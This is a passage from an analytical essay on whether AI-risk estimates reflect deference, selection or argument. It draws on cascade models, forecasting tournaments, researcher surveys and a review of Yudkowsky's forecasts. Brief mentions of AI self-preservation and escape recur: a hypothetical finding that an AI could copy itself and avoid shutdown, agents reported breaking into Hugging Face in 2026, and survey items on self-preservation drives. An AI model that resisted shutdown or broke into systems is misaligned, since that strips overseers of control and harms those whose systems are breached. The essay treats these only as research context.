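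When people's errors are unrelated, they tend to cancel out in the average, so adding more people makes it more precise. Adding people helps less when their errors tend to go the same way. If *n* people are equally accurate and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, their average is only as precise as that of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent people.

| Number of opinions | Worth at ρ = 0 | Worth at ρ = 0.1 | Worth at ρ = 0.5 |
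|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

At a correlation of 0.5, a hundred opinions are worth about two independent ones, and nine hundred more add almost nothing. However large the crowd, its opinions can't be worth more than 1/ρ independent ones, where ρ is the correlation. If a hundred people divide equally into ten groups, and everyone in a group has copied the same person, the formula gives ten. The researcher Sam Clarke suspects that forecasts of when AGI will arrive stem from about ten people. If he is right, those forecasts are in roughly this situation.

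The correlation that matters is between people's errors, and nobody can measure it for p(doom) because nobody knows the right answer. The figure of 0.5 is therefore only an illustration. Agreement alone is no reason to discount a group, since a hundred good astronomers will all give the same date for an eclipse. Shared textbooks, training and blind spots can also make people's errors highly correlated without any deference.

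A group whose estimates carry only as much information as two independent opinions may still be right. The formula shows how much confidence the group's size should add, but not whether its estimate is too high or too low. To argue that it is either, a critic needs some reason to think the errors lean one way.

### How a crowd stops learning

Copying can also stop information from reaching a group. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) showed in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* that this can happen even if everybody is rational. In their simplest model, people decide one after another whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be worthwhile or not. Each person has a private hint about whether it is worthwhile and can see what everyone before her chose, but not their hints.

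Suppose each hint is right 70% of the time, and people follow their own hint when their information is evenly balanced. The first person follows his hint, so everyone can tell what it was. The second person also follows hers, since it either agrees with his or exactly cancels it. If both adopt, the third person knows of two favourable hints and adopts even if her own is unfavourable. The fourth person therefore learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position she was. From then on everyone copies, which is called an information cascade, and the group learns nothing from later hints.

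The first two hints are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time. The other 42% of the time they cancel, and the third person starts over. The group's chance of ending up in a wrong cascade is therefore 9/(49 + 9), or about 15.5%. Bikhchandani and his co-authors had people settle ties by tossing a coin, which raises the chance to about 24.7%, because the second person sometimes goes against her own hint and appears to agree with the first.

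Each person is right to follow, since she would be wrong 30% of the time if she relied on her own hint. But following also keeps her hint from everyone after her, and a thousand people who shared their hints would almost never be wrong. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) point out in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a survey of the research that followed, that a few people who trust their own hints too much can therefore help the group.

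The model is especially relevant to a field with a famous founder. If the first person's hint is right 71% of the time and everyone else's is right 70% of the time, everyone after him follows his choice even when their own hints disagree. The group's answer then depends on one hint and is wrong 29% of the time, even though its first member is slightly better informed than before. The ancient Hebrew high court guarded against this by having its junior judges vote first. Toby Ord did something similar in 2017 when he asked his colleagues to draw their forecasts for AGI without seeing one another's.

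Chance differences in early choices can also have a large effect on what a group ends up choosing. The survey describes an experiment with several separate music markets, in which people could see which songs others had downloaded. A song's rank in one market was only weakly related to its rank in another. Nobody can rerun the history of AI safety with a different founder to see whether its estimates would change.

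But rational people in a cascade agree without becoming nearly certain. The third person in the example has seen two hints, which justify odds of 49:9, or a probability of 84.5%. If she understands how the cascade works, seeing a thousand others follow won't make her more confident. To reach 99%, people would need stronger evidence, or would have to mistake the followers for independent witnesses, as the newcomer who reached 88% did.

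A modest piece of public evidence can also reverse a cascade, because everyone knows that little information supports the common choice. If high estimates of AI risk rested on a rational cascade, a well-publicised criticism like Garfinkel's could shift many of them. Estimates that people held out of loyalty, or because they found the arguments strong, would move less.

### Whether a forum works like this

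Unlike the people in the model, members of LessWrong and the EA Forum publish their reasons, often at length. In their 1992 paper, Bikhchandani and colleagues compare people who see only earlier choices with people who also see the hints behind them. In the second case, a bad start doesn't last, because the hints accumulate until they outweigh it. A complete cascade is therefore unlikely among people who read and answer one another's arguments.

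A probability also gives more information than a yes or no. If everyone else says 50% and a person's own evidence makes her slightly less worried, she can say 45%, and others can learn from the difference. In the 2021 survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues explain that cascades usually don't form when people's choices respond to every small change in what they believe.

Rounding weakens this protection. In one version of the model in the survey, people choose among evenly spaced numbers from 0 to 1, each picking the one closest to her own probability. If hints are right only 51% of the time, a choice of 49 numbers works no better than a choice of three. The 49 numbers are about two points apart, and a single hint moves a person only one point from 50%, so she still says 50% and nobody learns which hint she had. People who state a p(doom) tend to choose round numbers such as 10%, 50% or 90%,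 so small private doubts can easily go unreported, even though a thousand of them might have justified a large change.

Published arguments are also only part of what people know. Listing arguments is much easier than writing down how one weighs them. Many people see only the estimate, in a headline or a table. If a machine learning engineer finds the case unconvincing and goes back to her own work, nobody else sees the weak evidence her judgment provides.

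The cascade model fits decisions better than estimates. People either change careers or don't, and funders either support a project or turn it down. A student can see that hundreds of able people have left good jobs to work on AI safety, but not how many considered it and decided against it, or why. TsviBT's decision to work on decision theory mainly because Yudkowsky was doing so is much closer to a cascade than the argument between Harms and the blogger about reinforcement learning.

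### A high average without any copying

Suppose five equally large groups of people put the chance of catastrophe at 1%, 5%, 10%, 30% and 60%. Their average estimate is about 21%. If only the people at 30% and 60% are worried enough to join the AI safety community, its members will average 45%. Selection alone produces this higher average, without anyone deferring to anyone else or making a mistake.

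The effect remains without such a sharp cut-off. If people from every group join in proportion to their estimates, so that someone at 60% is twice as likely to join as someone at 30%, the members still average about 44%.

Selection can produce low averages too. If the other three groups all go into ordinary AI development, the developers will average about 5%. Someone who surveyed both professions might conclude that one was hysterical or the other complacent, when the averages differed only because people had chosen work that suited their existing beliefs.

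None of this shows that 21% is right. The two worried groups might be worried because they had read more about the subject, in which case 45% could be the better estimate. Bengio read up on AI safety after he became concerned about how fast AI was improving, so concern and knowledge can each lead to the other. To show that selection has distorted the community's estimate, a critic would have to show that people's views before they joined had little to do with how much they knew.

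Selection can also affect which conclusions get published. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profits had unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. That gap could appear without researchers copying one another. Some of it might be innocent, since companies may pay to study only their most promising drugs. The same ambiguity arises when funders who worry about AI support researchers who report alarming results.

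Arguments can be selected as well as people. Suppose there are eight equally strong arguments about AI risk, four that double the odds of catastrophe and four that halve them. A reader who starts at 10% and hears all eight stays at 10%. If nobody has written down the four reassuring ones, which is roughly what Sempere suspects, she ends at odds of 16:9, or about 64%. Her independent impression is then wrong, even though she judged every argument she heard correctly.

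Selection and deference can work together. A newcomer who joins with an estimate of 30% finds that members average 45%. If she treats them as a fair sample of informed opinion and moves halfway, she will report 37.5%, even though their average may only reflect who joined. A survey of members wouldn't reveal this shift, because someone who arrived at 60% and someone who rose to 60% after joining would give the same answer.

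## What surveys and forecasting studies show about deference

Testing the charge properly would require following newcomers for several years and recording their estimates when they first heard about AI risk, after they had read the arguments, and then after they had learned what the people around them believed. Researchers have instead studied the question piecemeal, by asking people whose views they defer to, comparing groups that disagree, having those groups debate each other, and measuring opinions before and after a reading or a talk.

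Deference, persuasion and selection would all leave traces in such data, but some of the traces would look alike.

| What researchers might observe | If people defer | If arguments persuade them | If worried people join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates rise when people learn that someone they admire is worried | Yes | No | No |
| Estimates rise after people study the arguments, whoever presents them | No | Yes | No |
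| Estimates were already high before people met the community | No | No | Yes |
| People who know the arguments better are more worried | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last row is the hardest to interpret. Someone who defers picks up the community's vocabulary along with its estimates, someone who was persuaded had to learn the arguments first, and someone who was already frightened had more reason to read about the danger. We therefore can't infer how people became worried from the finding that worried people are better informed.

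### Whom people say they follow

The most direct measurement of deference is Clarke and McCaffary's *Deference on AI timelines* (2023). In October 2022, four months after Garfinkel's post, they asked users of the EA Forum and LessWrong to name the three people they deferred to most, in order, about when advanced AI would arrive. The survey was open to anyone who saw the invitation, and 91 people responded.

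Respondents most often named themselves, meaning that they relied on their independent impressions, and Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy. Each of these answers came up at least twice as often as any other. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next, each named roughly twice as often, or more, as anyone further down. Giving extra points to people in first or second place changed the order a little but not the general picture.

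Yudkowsky wasn't the main authority on this question, even if mentions of MIRI are added to his, since Cotra had at least twice as many mentions as he did and MIRI came below the middle group. Clarke and McCaffary grouped Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky into a single Open Philanthropy cluster because they thought some people on the list held views that depended on similar assumptions or arguments. If these 91 people are representative, people who deferred about timelines in late 2022 most often deferred to those around Open Philanthropy, whose dates Yudkowsky considered far too late. That fits Yudkowsky's complaint better than Garfinkel's.

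But the question was about timelines, not p(doom). Cotra was an obvious person to name because she had written a long report on timelines, and the same people might have named Yudkowsky more often if they had been asked how hard alignment is. People can also defer to both. Suppose someone takes from Cotra a 60% chance that AGI arrives by a certain date, and from Yudkowsky a 95% chance that it then kills everyone. They would put the risk at 57%, which makes them a pessimist, but they could still truthfully name Cotra as the person they defer to on timelines.

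The answers don't show how much people deferred, either. Someone who relied almost entirely on her own judgement could still list two other people, and a person listed second might have accounted for 40% of a respondent's view or for 2%. Respondents may also have disagreed about how much they had to check a borrowed belief before it counted as independent.

Some of the people who named themselves probably shouldn't have. One commenter thought the results might better describe whom people claim to defer to, since even in an anonymous survey it's uncomfortable to admit that you have no view of your own. A respondent wrote afterwards that they may have claimed an "inside view" when they had some confusion, some objections to other people's methods, and beliefs picked up from spending time with a group. They thought they had absorbed Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dates from the general mood, and would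 have given those forecasts less weight if they had come across them for the first time. Another reader suspected that some of the less famous people on the list were deferring to the more famous ones.

This suggests that the survey understates deference, though nobody can say by how much. The survey is good evidence that a few names had a lot of influence among keen forum users, and that people can sincerely but wrongly believe their view is their own.

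### Experts, forecasters and their ties to the community

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues ran from June to October 2022, provides better data on the estimates themselves. Its 169 participants included experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology and other dangers, as well as superforecasters, whose good records come from questions about the next year or two. They estimated the chances of various disasters by 2100 and tried to persuade one another.

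On AI, the median specialist gave a 3% chance of human extinction and a 12% chance of a catastrophe, which the organisers defined as more than a tenth of humanity dying within a five-year period. The median superforecaster gave 0.38% for extinction and 2.13% for catastrophe. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues), which reports on a later project, repeats these figures.

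Neither group's estimates were close to the pessimists'. The typical AI specialist in the tournament gave a low single-digit percentage chance of extinction, roughly the same as Garfinkel's estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe. Even among people who know the subject, only a minority give estimates above 50%, and the dispute about deference is largely about how that minority arrived at its estimates.

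The tournament's experts weren't a neutral sample, however. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to a passage of the full report quoted in a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The organisers had advertised on the EA Forum, where *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament* invited people to apply by answering questions about their views on existential risk. Some of the experts were generalists who study such risks at think tanks.

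An overlap of 42% could strongly affect the median. In the most extreme case, if every expert who had been to a meetup gave a higher figure than every expert who hadn't, the overall median would be higher than about 86% of the non-attenders' estimates (50 out of every 58). The real effect is surely smaller, and the 42% covers experts on every subject, not only AI. Going to a meetup also isn't the same as deferring. Some people go because they're already worried, and others become worried because of what they hear there.

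Experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI in percentage points, but the relative gap was nearly as large for nuclear war. A commenter on the announcement pointed out that the experts' median for extinction through nuclear war was 0.55%, about seven times the superforecasters' 0.074%. The AI specialists' 3% for AI was about eight times the superforecasters' figure. Since nobody attributes the nuclear gap to deference to Yudkowsky, the comparison suggests that some of the AI gap has nothing to do with AI's founding thinkers either.

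Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. Selection explains this fairly easily, since some people expect disaster more readily than others, and people who think a danger is likely are more inclined to study it for a living. Deference to one thinker on AI would raise only the AI estimates, and though deference to effective altruism as a whole might raise several, it doesn't fit the nuclear figures well. Toby Ord, one of the movement's best-known writers on existential risk, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at only 0.1% over a century, so experts who had copied him would have given a lower figure than they did.

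This makes an eightfold gap between specialists and other careful forecasters less suspicious than it first appears, but it doesn't show that selection also explains the pessimists. An estimate of 90% is thirty times the specialists' median.

### Misjudging what others believe

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal article on the tournament, reports a finding closer to Garfinkel's mechanism. Participants made their own forecasts and predicted one another's, and those who were strongly worried about AI overestimated how worried other people were about its long-range risks.

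An error like this can distort estimates even when people defer only modestly. Suppose a woman's independent impression is 10%, and she believes her colleagues average 30% when they really average 15%. If she moves halfway towards them, as she might reasonably do, she'll report 20%. With the right information she would have reported 12.5%. Garfinkel thought newcomers took near-certainty for the expert view because they had heard only the most alarming experts. If he was right, deference would have inflated their estimates in the same way.

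The cause could also run the other way. People often assume that others think as they do, so a high estimate might produce the mistaken belief about everyone else. The organisers found that the participants who were best at predicting others' answers gave lower estimates of every risk. This is at best indirect evidence that the sceptics are right about AI, because where most people give low figures, anyone who assumes that others resemble her will predict their answers better if her own figure is low.

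People's estimates can also move for reasons unrelated to trust or argument. In a survey of the public connected with the tournament, people who answered in odds, such as one in a million, gave chances of extinction about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, since most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. But a newcomer without a settled view is more like the public. If everyone around her is debating whether the figure is 20% or 80%, she may never consider 0.1%, even if she trusts none of them and hasn't yet heard their reasons.

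### What happened when the two sides argued

The tournament offered money for persuading others, yet few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Karger and colleagues write that this would be puzzling if the participants were carefully weighing clues about the distant future. It's less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when nobody will be able to check them for decades. In support of this, they note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run. (On near-term questions that resolved by mid-2025, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports.)

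The lack of movement is weaker evidence than it looks, because many participants hardly argued. 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One participant recalled that their team was a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, and that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time they had basically forgotten the question. Another thought that strong team identities had made people stubborn.

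In April and May 2023 the same researchers (Rosenberg and colleagues) tried again with a smaller group and much closer contact. They recruited eleven "sceptics", who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament, and eleven "concerned" participants, whom they expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in effective altruism. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Participants read background material, debated on a forum, and had one-to-one calls with members of the other group in which each had to summarise the other's views.

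The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% at the start to 0.12% at the end, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. One of the six cited a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared, the only reason given that sounds like an argument from the debate. Three cited signs that governments and the public were starting to take the risk seriously.

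Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why the groups stayed so far apart. When the organisers asked everyone for the best arguments on each side, the two groups gave similar lists. Sceptics said that extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is very hard, and that theory without real examples deserves little weight. The concerned participants listed much the same points for the sceptics' side. One concerned participant, whom the report calls Yael, said that both extinction and survival seem to require many things to happen together.

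The remaining difference was in their starting assumptions. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group began from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones. A person could adopt either assumption from the people around her without copying anyone's estimate. An essay that teaches readers to see AI as a new species may influence their estimates more than any probability it contains, and they would regard the resulting estimates as their own judgement.

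The result counts against the reply that good arguments are enough. The sceptics were able people who read the case for worry, questioned specialists from DeepMind and Open Philanthropy, and could repeat the arguments accurately, but they hardly changed their estimates. If those arguments persuade people by themselves, we would expect at least a few of the eleven to have become seriously alarmed, but the highest final estimate among them was 2%. A defender can fairly answer that the organisers picked people who had already rejected the case during the tournament, which excluded anyone the arguments could easily persuade.

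The result counts equally against a crude version of the deference charge, on which people simply adopt the estimates of whichever expert they are talking to. The sceptics spent two months with people who knew much more about AI and gave much higher estimates, but their own estimates didn't drift towards those higher ones.

They may adopt the numbers of people they already trust, though. The organisers looked for "cruxes", questions about events by 2030 whose answers would change a participant's estimate. For both groups, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably less because people conform to their friends than because a change of mind among people whose reasoning you trust suggests that surprising new information has appeared. But somebody who raises her estimate because her peers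 raised theirs, without finding out why, is deferring in the sense used here, though that may be sensible.

This is the clearest sign in any of these studies that people let others' opinions affect their own estimates of catastrophe. It appeared on both sides, since the sceptics also treated one another's views as evidence. But it concerns what people expected to do in a hypothetical situation, and we can't infer how common it is from two groups of eleven, chosen because they disagreed.

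Other people's alarm can even make someone more hopeful. One concerned participant lowered their estimate from 60% to 30%, partly because of the shift in public opinion and a statement by most of the field's leading figures about the danger. Someone deferring to those figures would have taken the statement as a reason for more fear, but this participant already believed in the danger and thought the statement made humanity more likely to slow down.

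The sceptics also said they would respond to real-world evidence, such as a finding by METR or a similar group that an AI system could copy itself and avoid shutdown. But learning by 2030 whether such a finding had been made would be expected to narrow the gap between the median pair only from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points, partly because sceptics who start at 0.1% can't expect to move far. Such demonstrations were still hypothetical in 2023, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 are closer to them than anything the participants had seen.

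Much of the disagreement was also about timing. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance of at least one very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction, a halving of the population or a collapse in human well-being, and the median concerned participant gave 40%. The sceptics expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by about 2450, and the concerned group expected this by 2045. Whether someone counts as a pessimist on p(doom) can therefore depend heavily on their timelines, and forum users told Clarke and McCaffary that they deferred on timelines.

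The concerned group's initial estimates ranged from 4% to 65% and averaged 28%, so most of its members were moderates rather than real pessimists. The project helps explain why someone at 20% and someone at 0.1% don't converge, but it is much less informative about how someone reaches 90%.

### Researchers outside the community

Most machine learning researchers have little contact with AI safety circles, so their estimates roughly indicate what people believe without that community's influence. In October 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals. It asked them for the chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Depending on the question, between a third and a half of respondents gave at least 10%.

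Very few of these respondents had thought at length about AI's long-term effects, and probably few had taken their figures from Yudkowsky. A 5% risk of extinction would still be extraordinarily high for any other technology, so deference to a few founders doesn't seem necessary to explain how worried moderates are. The average was three times the median because a minority gave much higher figures. As one reader of the results regretted, the survey didn't measure how much work respondents had done on AI safety, so it can't show whether that minority had closer ties to the community.

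The figures are also imprecise. A narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment because humans fail to control advanced AI, had a higher median of 10%. Taken literally, these answers are inconsistent, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome and can't be more likely than all of them together. One reader thought that many people write 5% to mean "a small chance, I don't know".

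Only 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts approached took part, and critics suspected that worried researchers were more likely to answer. A defender of the survey calculated that if 40% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of a terrible outcome, and such people were three times as likely to respond as everyone else, the true share would be about 20%. The defender thought a factor of three implausible, because the invitation described the survey as being about progress in AI, and the largest differences in response between known groups, such as academics and industry researchers, were about 1.5 times. At that rate the true share would be around 30%. Even 20% would be a substantial number of worried researchers, but the survey is a poor guide to how the worry spreads.

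The survey evidence is a little more useful for comparing years. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, Hinton and Bengio began to warn the public, and many famous scientists signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Researchers brought forward their forecasts of human-level AI by one to five decades, yet their typical estimate of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5–10%. That estimate might have risen if researchers had been deferring strongly to the most eminent people in their field. But people who answer in round numbers can become noticeably more worried without changing their answer, and the 2023 survey drew on six venues, while the 2022 survey drew on two.

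### Knowing more and worrying more

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) examined whether people more familiar with the arguments are more concerned. He emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses, mostly from academics who work on AI. He asked how well they knew four ideas from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning, and how much they agreed with nine statements about the danger. He didn't ask for their p(doom).

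About 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought that people generally overstate them. Familiarity with safety ideas was low. For instance, 63% had at most heard the name of instrumental convergence, one of the starting points of *AGI Ruin*. People who knew the ideas better tended to be more worried. Of those who knew about scalable oversight (ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others.

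Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it, but his data allow other readings. The relationship is fairly weak. Knowing about instrumental convergence had a correlation of 0.23 with rejecting the claim that the risks are overstated, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. Some of that correlation may come from the safety researchers in the sample, who were by far the least inclined to think the risks overstated. There were at most about ten of them, mostly from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the study. People join such a fellowship deliberately, and by the time they answer a survey they have learned the vocabulary, met the community and heard its estimates.

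The most worried respondents were also slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning. Field thinks this is because they are concerned with future systems rather than present ones. A sceptic could say instead that they worry because they don't know how AI systems actually work. Field's survey doesn't show which explanation is right, or whether the safety literature persuades its readers or attracts people who already agree with it.

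One of his results does count against deference as the only source of worry. About half of respondents (51%) agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in advanced AI, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. Only 37% knew more about that concept than its name, so at least 14% accepted something like the conclusion without studying the idea under the name safety researchers use. Trust in Yudkowsky would be an odd explanation for their agreement, since they could have worked the idea out or met it in a film.

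### Opinions before and after

Studies that measure people twice come closer to showing causes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes how the organisers of a talk and two-sided conversation at Harvard surveyed their audience before and after it. The median estimate of existential risk from advanced AI, if people develop it unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. Afterwards, 96% agreed that the risk should be a global priority.

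This is a large change for one event. A listener who moved from 50% to 70% updated as if they had heard evidence more than twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. But the audience was already unusual. People who arrived at 50% either had thought about the subject before or were the kind of people who go to a talk about it because it alarms them. The question also assumed that nothing would slow AI down, which pushes estimates up.

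Those who knew least about the subject changed their views most. This makes sense if the talk persuaded people, because someone who has already heard the arguments learns little by hearing them again. But it also fits Garfinkel's description of newcomers, who are readier to trust a speaker because they don't know which other experts disagree. People whose views changed more also became more confident, which the study interprets as a sign that they were genuinely updating their beliefs. But someone impressed by an assured speaker would also become more worried and more certain. Opinions recorded straight after a talk may not last until the following month.

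Field's survey included a small experiment. Each participant read one of four short texts, chosen at random: an excerpt by Stuart Russell on alignment, a warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy about new technologies in general, a vivid scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a WIRED article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction and served as a baseline. Participants then rated the nine statements again. They became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the three alarming texts had about the same effect as the WIRED article.

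Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, around 22 for each text, so Field could have detected only a large effect. The difference between the experts and the Harvard audience is still suggestive. People with a professional background in AI barely responded to a few minutes' reading, while members of the public responded strongly to an evening with an in-person speaker. This could mean that arguments persuade people who haven't heard them before, or that a speaker's presence persuades people more than the arguments do.

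Assigning the texts at random stopped worried people from choosing the most alarming one. It couldn't separate persuasion from deference, because the texts differed in author as well as argument. Russell's excerpt got the best ratings for plausibility. He co-wrote a leading AI textbook, and Field included his text as a summary by a highly esteemed expert. Even if the excerpt had clearly raised readers' concern, the study couldn't have shown how much of the effect came from Russell's reasoning and how much from his reputation.

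## Does Yudkowsky's forecasting record earn extra trust?

Anyone who defers to Yudkowsky about the danger needs some reason to think he is reliable. Garfinkel accepts that Yudkowsky's long experience and his part in developing the arguments count in his favour. But *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* describes six episodes from Yudkowsky's career that Garfinkel thinks show a mixed record and a tendency to state dramatic views too confidently. Garfinkel says that he cherry-picked them and that a complete survey would make Yudkowsky look better. The six episodes can therefore show what sort of mistakes Yudkowsky makes, but not how often he makes them. A forecaster who made sixty bold claims and was right about nine in ten would still have six failures.

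### Nanotechnology and a home-made AGI

At about twenty, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology, the ability to build things atom by atom, to arrive suddenly and by default wipe out humanity. In an essay he last updated in 1999, he pointed out that machines could already place single atoms precisely, and guessed that the full technology would come "no later than 2010". He thought somebody was virtually certain to misuse it deliberately. He believed civilisation would either create superintelligence or destroy itself, so he badly wanted superintelligence to come first. As Garfinkel understands it, this was a large part of the reason for founding the institute that became MIRI, which at first set out to build AGI itself.

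The technology had not arrived by 2010. Yudkowsky's defenders usually reply that he was very young when he made the prediction. One commenter compared the criticism to digging up somebody's school essay about communism, and listed some silly beliefs of their own from that age. They thought part of Yudkowsky's essay dated from 1996, when he was about 17. On his website, Yudkowsky also asks readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name.

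Garfinkel mentions Yudkowsky's age twice and accepts that the example may be unfair. But he thinks the forecast is very different from a school essay, since Yudkowsky had thought hard about the subject, reached an unusual view, founded an organisation because of it and spent years working there. The forecast also closely resembles Yudkowsky's current one, that a new technology will almost certainly kill everyone. Another commenter distinguished two excuses that defenders tend to combine. The forecast's age is a good reason not to take it too seriously, but that Yudkowsky disowned it after seeing it was false is a bad one, because almost anybody would.

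If a prediction of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to confirm it, so everyone alive who predicted extinction by a date now past was wrong. That alone doesn't show they reason badly. But this doesn't excuse the nanotechnology forecast, because the technology never arrived, and people could have seen it arrive without all dying at once.

Garfinkel's next example is Yudkowsky's own attempt to build AGI. In 2001 the institute's best guess was that its AI would "reach transhumanity" between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. The institute started work on a programming language for this AI, called Flare, and promised in the documentation that it would include concepts nobody had seen in a language before. In 2005 Yudkowsky was still describing the brilliant people he would need for a very small team to build AGI from his theory. The institute didn't build AGI, and Garfinkel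 knows of no promising later work based on its early design. He admits that he hadn't properly read the technical papers, so he is judging them mostly by the lack of later work that built on them.

The commenter who brought up school essays replied that the 2001 document calls its dates only a guess and says they depend heavily on funding. They also thought a range ending in 2020 wasn't absurd at the time, since faster chips and more talent might have brought AGI sooner. The 2005 page is harder to excuse, because Yudkowsky was in his mid-twenties by then and wrote it after the period he has disowned.

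One defender argues that Yudkowsky's dates count in his favour. In 1999 Yudkowsky also wrote that 2020 was the most realistic date for a self-improving AI to far surpass human ability. The defender expects this to happen in the 2020s, and guesses that Yudkowsky would have given that decade about a 30% chance, when almost everyone else would have said zero and the most sensible people perhaps 1%. Yudkowsky did take the possibility seriously long before most people, and their views now look further from the truth than his. But the 30% is the defender's reconstruction, since Yudkowsky gave no probabilities in 1999. Anyone who credits him for the 2020 date should also count his 2001 forecast, which moved the most likely date to 2008 or 2010.

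### The debate with Robin Hanson

In 2008 Yudkowsky and Hanson debated the future of AI in what is known as the FOOM debate, after a nickname for an AI suddenly improving itself. In Yudkowsky's typical scenario, a small team much like those of the time, working in a basement, would find a few deep insights and write an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. The AI would need little computing power, and AI technology would have hardly affected the world before then. Hanson thought Yudkowsky was underrating computing power and "content", meaning data and accumulated knowledge. He expected progress to be more gradual and less concentrated in one project.

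Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky meant that the economy could grow by twenty orders of magnitude, a factor of a hundred billion billion, in a week. Yudkowsky said this didn't sound right except for the last stage, after the AI had nanotechnology. He suggested that it would take some number of years to bring the AI to a critical point, and that growth would then be two to six orders of magnitude before the AI had nanotechnology and more afterward. Garfinkel thinks the forecast would be very extreme even with ten orders of magnitude and a delay before the growth began.

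Garfinkel found Yudkowsky's reasons for this view weak. Yudkowsky argued that a person's genetic information fits in less than a gigabyte, that the brain doesn't look very complicated next to a computer's operating system, that a small change in design separates humans from chimpanzees, and that natural selection produced the human mind although it is a simple process. Garfinkel accepts that a fairly short program could probably match a person, but he doesn't think it follows that the program would need little computing power to run or train. Today's language models support him, since the code that trains them is short but takes a lot of computing power to run.

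Hanson's record has flaws too. He praised Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense, which Garfinkel now considers a clear dead end. Paul Christiano, comparing how the two men's views held up, thought Hanson's forecasts of when powerful AI would arrive looked bad, but that progress had been closer to Hanson's view in how gradual and widely spread it was. Yudkowsky thinks he did better than Hanson overall. He says AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, and then AlphaZero surprised people who expected gradual progress.

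Events since 2022 have strengthened Hanson's case on computing power and on how concentrated progress would be. AI has become a huge industry without any small project taking over the world, and several companies have stayed close behind one another. For example, *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) describes how the two companies announced, within days of each other, that their AIs had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, with the same score. An OpenAI researcher complained at the time that he was badly short of computing power.

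But the same episode also partly supports Yudkowsky. OpenAI said that its system was a general reasoning model with very little preparation for this particular contest, and that a small team had pursued an idea few people believed in. That fits Yudkowsky's bet on general insights better than Hanson's bet on accumulated content. The pace of progress also fits Yudkowsky's view better, since Hanson's dates look too late. Even so, the team worked inside a company with years of research and a great deal of hardware, so its situation was very different from that of a small team in a basement.

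None of this tests what happens once an AI can do most of the work of improving AI, which was the central issue in the debate. Yudkowsky describes his picture as business as usual "until the world starts to end sharply", so years of fairly smooth progress don't count for or against it. Christiano told him that if they both expected the same things over the next five years, Yudkowsky shouldn't say afterward that the world had looked the way he said.

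### Arguments he thought were strong

Garfinkel's fourth example concerns the early case for AI risk. He thinks the arguments behind Yudkowsky's estimate of around 50% in the early 2010s pointed to a real danger but had large gaps, and that Yudkowsky wrote as if they were close to decisive. Garfinkel's main objection is that the case relied on a very sudden takeoff, an idea many researchers have since found less convincing.

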